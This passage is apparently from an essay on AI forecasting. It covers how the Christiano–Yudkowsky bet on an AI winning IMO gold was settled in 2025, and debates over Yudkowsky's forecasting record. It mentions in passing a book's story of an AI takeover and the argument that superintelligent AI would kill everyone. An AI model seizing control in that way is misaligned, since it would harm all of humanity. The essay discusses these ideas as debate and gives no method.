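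Christiano put the chance of a silver or bronze medal at maybe 20%, and that result would change none of this and earn Yudkowsky nothing. If an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, Christiano would shift his view in the same direction, but less.

Christiano called the bet mostly a "brute test" of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so the result wouldn't reveal much about deep facts of intelligence. Theorem-proving had almost no trend and few competitors, so the result also wouldn't show whether trends continue or whether progress is smooth in fields where many people compete. Nor would it test his expectation of heavy investment in economically important AI. These were the main subjects of his argument with Yudkowsky about takeoff, so 20 percentage points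 was a large update for a result that had little bearing on most of that argument.

### Settling the terms

Yudkowsky and Christiano forecast slightly different events. Yudkowsky disliked the Grand Challenge's open-source requirement because a company might have the ability but keep its model private. He said he was forecasting "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which someone could demonstrate on past problems that the AI had never seen. Christiano didn't care about open source either, but his February post required an AI built before the contest. A system finished in October 2025 that then solved five of that July's problems would have met only Yudkowsky's wording.

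The difference caused confusion on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. A reader of Christiano's post had set up a market there on whether an AI would win gold by the end of 2025. It would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Some traders argued that a new model scoring gold on the 2024 paper should count. Christiano told traders that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest and expected Yudkowsky to agree. Yudkowsky told a user that he expected he and Christiano would figure out how the bet settled and hopefully write it up.

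Shortly before the July 2025 contest, Christiano posted detailed rules. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had solved enough of the 2025 problems to win gold without partial credit. The AI could write formal or ordinary proofs, but had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours. Its developers had to prepare their software, computers and settings beforehand. They could run many approaches in parallel if an automatic rule chose between them, but they could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He would also trust that the company had not adjusted its system to the problems if it made the attempt within a week.

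Christiano said he would have given about 10% to a version of the bet that allowed attempts on the 2025 paper until the end of the year. He wouldn't love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory on that basis, but he wouldn't think it crazy.

In the same comment, Christiano said he thought his first estimates had exaggerated the difficulty of problems in a field he knew, and that wanting to be consistent had probably kept his final estimate too low. He didn't think these mistakes were the main reason gold had become a real possibility, because public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

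### Silver in 2024 and gold in 2025

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of that year's six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. According to DeepMind's description, quoted in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), an online discussion of the result, people had translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. AlphaProof also trained during the contest on variations of the problems it was trying to solve.

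The rules Christiano posted a year later would have allowed the translation but not the extra time. In any case, he had said in 2022 that a silver medal would not count.

The 2025 contest took place in Australia on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. According to the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medalists graded each proof independently and then agreed on a score.

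Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved the same five problems and earned the same score. The IMO's own graders marked Gemini's work, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the gold-medal score in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025).

The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons between AI systems and human contestants, because a team's success can depend heavily on how long its system runs, how many attempts it makes and whether it reports failures. He declined to comment on any result whose methods the company had not disclosed in advance. Christiano's rules allowed some of the practices Tao listed, such as generating several solutions and submitting the best, if the AI did the choosing. Because the IMO had graded Gemini's work, the bet's result did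 not depend on OpenAI's grading.

The systems did not meet the Grand Challenge's own conditions. In a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Eric Wieser said on 21 July that he didn't think anyone was claiming they had, especially given the open-source requirement. Neither OpenAI nor Google had used Lean, which the challenge also required. But Christiano had dropped both requirements for the bet.

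The Manifold market stood at about 40% before OpenAI's announcement, according to a commenter in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, and jumped to 93% after it. A commenter under Christiano's post reported that the market later resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". Mowshowitz thought the result was not entirely clear-cut, since Christiano had largely doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem. But Christiano had listed that forecast separately, and gold was the only event for which both men had given a probability. Yudkowsky earned his one bit under the agreed scoring.

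### The hardest problem

No AI solved the hardest problem under Christiano's definition, so that forecast did well. He had chosen problem 6 by default, but problem 3 would replace it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. In 2024 problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted, and DeepMind's systems failed to solve it. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, so it counted, and neither company's model solved it.

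The substitution rule helped Christiano in 2024. AlphaProof solved problem 6 that year, though apparently not within the time limit, and very few human contestants solved it. But Christiano wrote the rule because he expected combinatorics to be especially hard for machines, and it was hard for them in both years.

Christiano gets no credit relative to Yudkowsky for this forecast, because Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem. Even if Yudkowsky had said 8%, twice Christiano's figure, Christiano would have scored only about 0.06 bits better than him.

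### How much the 2025 result showed

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the gold medals revealed little about progress in AI mathematics because of the particular problems set that year. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates olympiad problems for difficulty. He rated the five problems the models solved 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, which is easy to medium, and the sixth 50, or "brutal". An IMO paper usually has two hard problems, and only one other paper since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below.

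AI systems could already solve problems at that level. Gemini had solved one rated 30 from the US olympiad by May 2025, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. The sixth problem was much harder than anything an AI had solved, so the models' failure to solve it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability, since the models completed five problems without a logical gap and could submit only one solution to each.

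This is a good reason not to read much into the difference between AI in May 2025 and AI in July 2025. It is a weaker defense of Christiano's 8%, because he chose that figure in 2021 and had already allowed for an easy exam. He said that with four contests, one would probably suit a machine. Yudkowsky had bad luck too in 2024, when DeepMind's systems missed gold by one point, although they also exceeded the time limit.

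The type of system that won gold was also a surprise. Christiano had mainly worried that a more traditional theorem prover would win in a year with a low gold threshold. Before the 2025 contest, Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold. He gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6 or find a qualitatively creative solution. Two language models then solved problem 3, which turned out to be unusually easy. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt has since said that basically every frontier model has reached gold on the last IMO.

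By the terms of his 2022 post, Christiano should have raised his probabilities of a hard takeoff and of transformative AI by 2040, but by less than the full amounts, because an AI had won gold in only one of the four years and had not solved the hardest problem. He doesn't appear to have published new figures for either, and the joint account Yudkowsky hoped for doesn't appear to exist. Mowshowitz observed in July 2025 that many people put the probability of transformative AI by 2040 far above 40%, and that some gave 40% for dates as early as 2029.

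## Does a confident view of the end owe forecasts about the near term?

In 2021 Yudkowsky told Christiano that he was much surer of where AI would end up than of what it would do in the next few years. Others have since argued about whether someone can be that confident of an outcome and still decline to forecast the steps towards it.

### The end and the path

The end is sometimes easier to foresee than the near term. Suppose a gambler bets $1 on red at every spin of a European roulette wheel, on which 18 of the 37 pockets are red. After 100 spins she has about a 36% chance of being ahead, so nobody can predict with much confidence whether she will be. After 100,000 spins she will have lost about $2,700, give or take a few hundred, and she has practically no chance of being ahead.

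Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, compared predicting AI to predicting spaceflight in an exchange about the betting talks on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. He wrote that people can use physics to show that a probe will one day be sent to the Moon, but that it is much harder to say when, or what rockets will be able to do in five years. Bensinger said that Yudkowsky had never claimed special insight into AI's year-to-year progress, and that he would have been making near-term predictions back in 2010 or 2015 if he had thought he had it.

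Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make a similar argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think it is relatively easy to predict that people will eventually do what physics allows, as they did with flight, nuclear weapons and trips to the Moon, but much harder to predict when. The book includes a detailed story of an AI takeover, but Yudkowsky and Soares are confident only of its ending and don't expect events to follow the rest.

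Anyone can count the pockets on a roulette wheel and check the prediction against millions of past spins, but nobody has seen a superintelligent AI arrive. The book's examples are also all successes. Fusion power stations have looked physically possible since the 1950s, yet nobody sells electricity from one, and a forecast that they will arrive "eventually" can't be proved wrong by any particular date. Even if someone is bound to build superintelligent AI, showing that it would kill everyone takes a separate argument.

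The pace of AI progress may also affect the outcome, whereas the Moon was reachable whether rockets improved quickly or slowly. Christiano thinks that people can learn a lot about alignment from experiments on weaker systems, and that AI able to double the pace of AI research could greatly speed up alignment research too. If he is right, gradual progress makes survival more likely. Yudkowsky expects much of what people learn from weaker systems to fail on stronger ones. So their disagreement about how AI will develop is partly a disagreement about whether humanity will survive.

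Bensinger also described a way to bet on it. Christiano would list many specific predictions that follow from smooth progress, and Yudkowsky, who expects more surprises, would bet weakly against them all. Suppose Christiano gave each of 20 independent events a 90% chance and Yudkowsky gave each 75%. Yudkowsky would outscore Christiano by about 2.7 bits if 15 of them happened, but Christiano would win by about 2.1 bits if 18 did. Someone who finds the near future unpredictable can still earn credit, as long as he says how unpredictable he finds it. Alex Turner, the alignment researcher Bensinger was arguing with, objected that Yudkowsky hadn't done this. In Turner's view, Christiano would have been making risky predictions while Yudkowsky judged him against a standard he hadn't stated.

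Bensinger's defense explains why Yudkowsky might have few near-term forecasts, but someone with no insight would also have few. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that he knew of no other record, such as technical projects or good everyday predictions, that showed Yudkowsky's understanding. He thought the lack of one was OK, but also another reason to ask for forecasts or arguments. He found many of Yudkowsky's considerations good and clearly argued, but thought the conclusions were much more confident than the arguments justified.

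Whether Yudkowsky should offer near-term forecasts depends on what he is claiming. If he says that superintelligent AI would kill everyone for the reasons in his book, readers can examine those reasons, and his lack of a forecast for 2027 is no objection to them. But if he says that AlphaGo and GPT-3 vindicated his way of thinking, he is citing AI's progress toward superintelligence as evidence, and it is fair to ask him to forecast that progress.

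### The complaint about track records

In April 2022, Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for a weak form of AGI about five years earlier, and in May they moved it by about as much again. Yudkowsky mocked them on Twitter. He described a life spent watching other people "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", and said in May that the news hadn't changed his view.

In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022), a pseudonymous Metaculus forecaster, compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who always warns of a recession, says nobody can know when it will come, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 said a real track record needs enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking, all registered beforehand with numerical probabilities and terms clear enough for everyone to agree on what happened. Yudkowsky had no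 such record, and Jotto999 asked him to start one on a public Metaculus profile before sneering at people who had.

The post originally accused Yudkowsky of having "claimed" a great forecasting record. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, called this an unfair exaggeration, and Jotto999 changed the word to "implied". Kokotajlo believed his own AGI forecasts were better than Metaculus's, but he admitted he had little record to prove it and thought outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky.

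Yudkowsky had earlier said that he avoided naming years for AGI because he feared that the probabilities he put into words would be "stupider than my intuitions", and that dates would harm people's mental health. He acknowledged that he seemed to act as though the median date were well before 2050. Jotto999 answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found in his forecasting research, and that Yudkowsky's usual message was itself hard on people's mental health.

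Jotto999 also answered the objection that short-term questions can't test long-term judgment by comparing two hypothetical groups, one with well-calibrated forecasts on three-year AI questions and one without. Both may be hopeless at 30-year questions, but if anyone does well at those, they are more likely to come from the first group. This is plausible, but it is only a claim about probability, and nobody has yet been able to score 30-year forecasts about AGI.

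Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had implicitly predicted another update when he wondered aloud in April what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years. The update came within a month, and he claimed "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one". Eli Tyre, another commenter, pointed out that if the forecast had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and most people would have forgotten it.

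Another commenter, artifex, thought most Metaculus forecasters would also have expected a five-year drop at some point within three years, because such medians move around so much. For a separate Metaculus question about general AI, artifex put the chance of such a drop at 80%. That question's median also moved a long way in the other direction, from June 2036 at one point in July 2022 to July 2043 that September. The May drop on the weak-AGI question had a narrower cause than general alarm about AI. The weak-AGI question required one system to pass several unrelated tests, and one forecaster, David Johnston, had doubted that anyone would bother to build such a system. After DeepMind released Gato, a single model that could play games and handle text, he moved his date from 2034 to 2026.

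Bensinger agreed that Yudkowsky shouldn't get much public credit, because he hadn't said clearly beforehand how far off Metaculus was. But he thought Jotto999 had misread the claim. Yudkowsky had said that one estimate was wrong, and he could be right about that without being better than Metaculus at forecasting in general. Bensinger made a small update in Yudkowsky's favor. He also endorsed a list of points from Elizabeth van Nostrand, another LessWrong writer, including that a person can know a stock is overpriced without being able to say when it will fall.

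Christiano thought Bensinger was understating Yudkowsky's claims. Yudkowsky had said many times that he was better at prediction than other people, and had used this to dismiss their arguments. Christiano cited the "flatfooted" remark and an essay in which Yudkowsky called estimating AGI dates from biology "the trick that never works". Christiano later apologized for the tone of his comment and removed two phrases from it.

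Bensinger is right that someone can know one Metaculus number is wrong without being a good forecaster. But Yudkowsky's tweet was about how other people update in general, and one bad Metaculus question can't support a claim that broad.

### Why betting in public is risky

In the same discussion, Christiano said he would have preferred bets on more central topics than the Olympiad and expected the result of that bet to be "mostly noise". He also thought there was a good chance that both he and Yudkowsky would lose reputation by betting at all.

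One reason is that anyone who bets fairly quickly knows his position probably has flaws he hasn't noticed. Christiano's own Olympiad estimate had doubled after he looked through old papers. Another is that it is easier to taunt someone over a lost bet than to gloat about a win, so a bettor stands to lose more reputation than he can gain. He also mentioned adverse selection. People are most eager to accept bets on subjects where they know something the other side doesn't, so an open offer like Christiano's attracts the bets he is most likely to lose.

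A commenter called lc thought the risks were worse for someone known for warning about AI, because if Yudkowsky's dates are right, everyone will be dead, and if they are wrong, opponents will use them to call him a kook. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky's name was already synonymous with AI doom, so being vague about dates didn't protect him much. These risks make a shortage of bets weaker evidence that someone has nothing to say, but Christiano faced most of them too and still offered to bet.

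### The Higgs boson

In June 2022 Christiano gave two examples of Yudkowsky's views on how science works. One was a prediction that physicists would turn out to be wrong about the Higgs boson, the particle they expected from their theory of how other particles get mass.

duckduckMOO (2012), in *Eliezer apparently wrong about higgs boson*, quoted the original comment, which Yudkowsky posted on 2 November 2009. He predicted that the Higgs would not show up, because he didn't think modern physics "has its act sufficiently together" to have predicted it correctly, and he invited bets. Rolf Andreassen, a graduate student in particle physics, offered $25 at even odds. Andreassen would win if a five-sigma signal, the usual standard for a discovery in particle physics, appeared in the 2014 edition of a standard reference work, the *Review of Particle Physics*.

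CERN announced a new particle in July 2012. Andreassen offered to keep the bet open while physicists checked whether it was the Higgs, but Yudkowsky preferred to pay immediately. He wrote that physicists were more competent than he had thought. He said he would revise his views slightly on fields such as dietary science, and more on fields closer to physics. The AI Alignment Forum's *Bets Registry* records that the five-sigma evidence appeared in the 2014 edition.

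Christiano was therefore right about this prediction. A commenter on the 2012 thread thought it hardly counted, since physics wasn't Yudkowsky's specialty and he had bet only at even odds. If Yudkowsky gave the Higgs a 50% chance, someone who gave it 90% would have gained about 0.85 bits on him, slightly less than Yudkowsky later gained from the Olympiad bet. His loss would be larger if his real estimate was lower. But he volunteered the prediction, and he was betting on his low opinion of an established scientific field, which is more relevant than the physics.

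One of Jotto999's commenters noted that the registry listed two losses for Yudkowsky and no wins. The other loss was on whether his Harry Potter novel would win a Hugo Award. He staked $5 against $100, so he needed only about a 5% chance of winning to break even, and the loss is almost no evidence about his judgment.

The registry also lists a bet on whether AI will end the world. In 2008 a commenter called Unknown paid Yudkowsky $10. Yudkowsky must pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI without trying to make it safe and the world doesn't end. Ignoring interest, this is a good bet for him only if he thinks the chance he'll have to pay is below 1%. That is a very confident forecast, but nobody can score it until such an AI exists.

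### Small groups and the debate with Hanson

Christiano's other example was Yudkowsky's view that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a team of programmers who find some deep new insights, go down to their basement and write an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe this.

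Christiano had already discussed this in May 2022, in a comment on Jotto999's post. AI projects cost billions of dollars by then, and he wrote that the idea of a nine-person team taking over the world seemed "even more improbable and crazy" than in 2008. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed and expected teams of about ten to keep pushing the field forward. Ten months later, another commenter counted 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, though he still expected small groups to stay within about a year of the leaders.

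The May 2022 remark came up again in 2025, after the researcher Steven Byrnes published an essay defending the basement scenario. Byrnes thinks the most dangerous AI will come from a method quite unlike today's language models, and that a small team could still find it. His essay originally said that Christiano considered the small-group view a failed prediction, but he changed the wording after a reader pointed out that Christiano had called only the Higgs prediction incorrect. Christiano had also said in 2022 that the small-group prediction wasn't settled, though it was clear "which way the wind blows". The leading systems of 2026 still come from very large companies, which favors Christiano, but Yudkowsky's forecast was about the AI that takes over, which nobody has built.

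Yudkowsky is partly right that he came out of the 2008 debate better than Hanson. Hanson had expected AI to be able to use Cyc, a hand-entered database of common-sense facts, well before it could understand ordinary writing. Language models have clearly proved that wrong. Hanson also dismissed as "pure fantasy" reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's overall view in 2008 was better than Hanson's, and unusually good on whether general methods would beat specialized ones. But he thought Yudkowsky looked bad on small groups and on his expectation that AI would pass quickly from mediocre to excellent human performance.

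Yudkowsky counts the surprising progress since 2008 against Hanson, as he did in 2021. He had not expected such simple architectures to produce general abilities, or those abilities to grow so fast with more computing power. But he also said this made it more plausible that AI could stay for a while at interesting levels below superintelligence, which is closer to what Christiano expects.

Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) counted the same development in Hanson's favor. Hanson had argued in 2008 that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", roughly what people now call data, and both have been central to AI progress since. Either reading is reasonable, because Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about several things at once and neither gave probabilities, which lets people keep choosing the part of the debate that suits them.

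### How much should old mistakes count?

Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. His clearest examples were two early predictions. In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it would probably lead to human extinction. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had treated his early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had large gaps.

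Garfinkel himself called these examples cherry-picked. After a long discussion, he conceded that he hadn't done enough to support his main claim about deference, and said he might drop the example about whether theorems on rational choice are informative about future AI. He did not accept that the nanotechnology prediction was like a silly high-school essay. He pointed out that few people that age decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone and found an organization to deal with it. He also thought the prediction closely resembled what Yudkowsky now says about AI.

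Nanotechnology looked physically possible, so by the reasoning in the 2025 book, it was easy to predict that someone would eventually build it. Yudkowsky got the date wrong, which the book treats as the hard part. His 1999 mistake therefore doesn't refute the defense that someone can foresee the end without foreseeing the path, but it does show that he was once confident about timing, which he now says nobody can predict.

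Richard Ngo objected that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for breaking new ground. He argued that most people have no comparable errors because they never made big claims, and that counting errors this way rewards those who keep quiet. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought people should correct for that and still take his general outlook seriously, since it had led Yudkowsky to identify AI risk long before most others did.

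Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker is different from giving reliable probabilities. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, explained why the probabilities matter to someone deciding where to spend money. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of AI doom at 99.99%. If that is right, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters only in the one case in 10,000 where AI doesn't kill everyone first, so the work loses nearly all its value. If the chance of AI doom is below 50%, the work keeps more than half its value.
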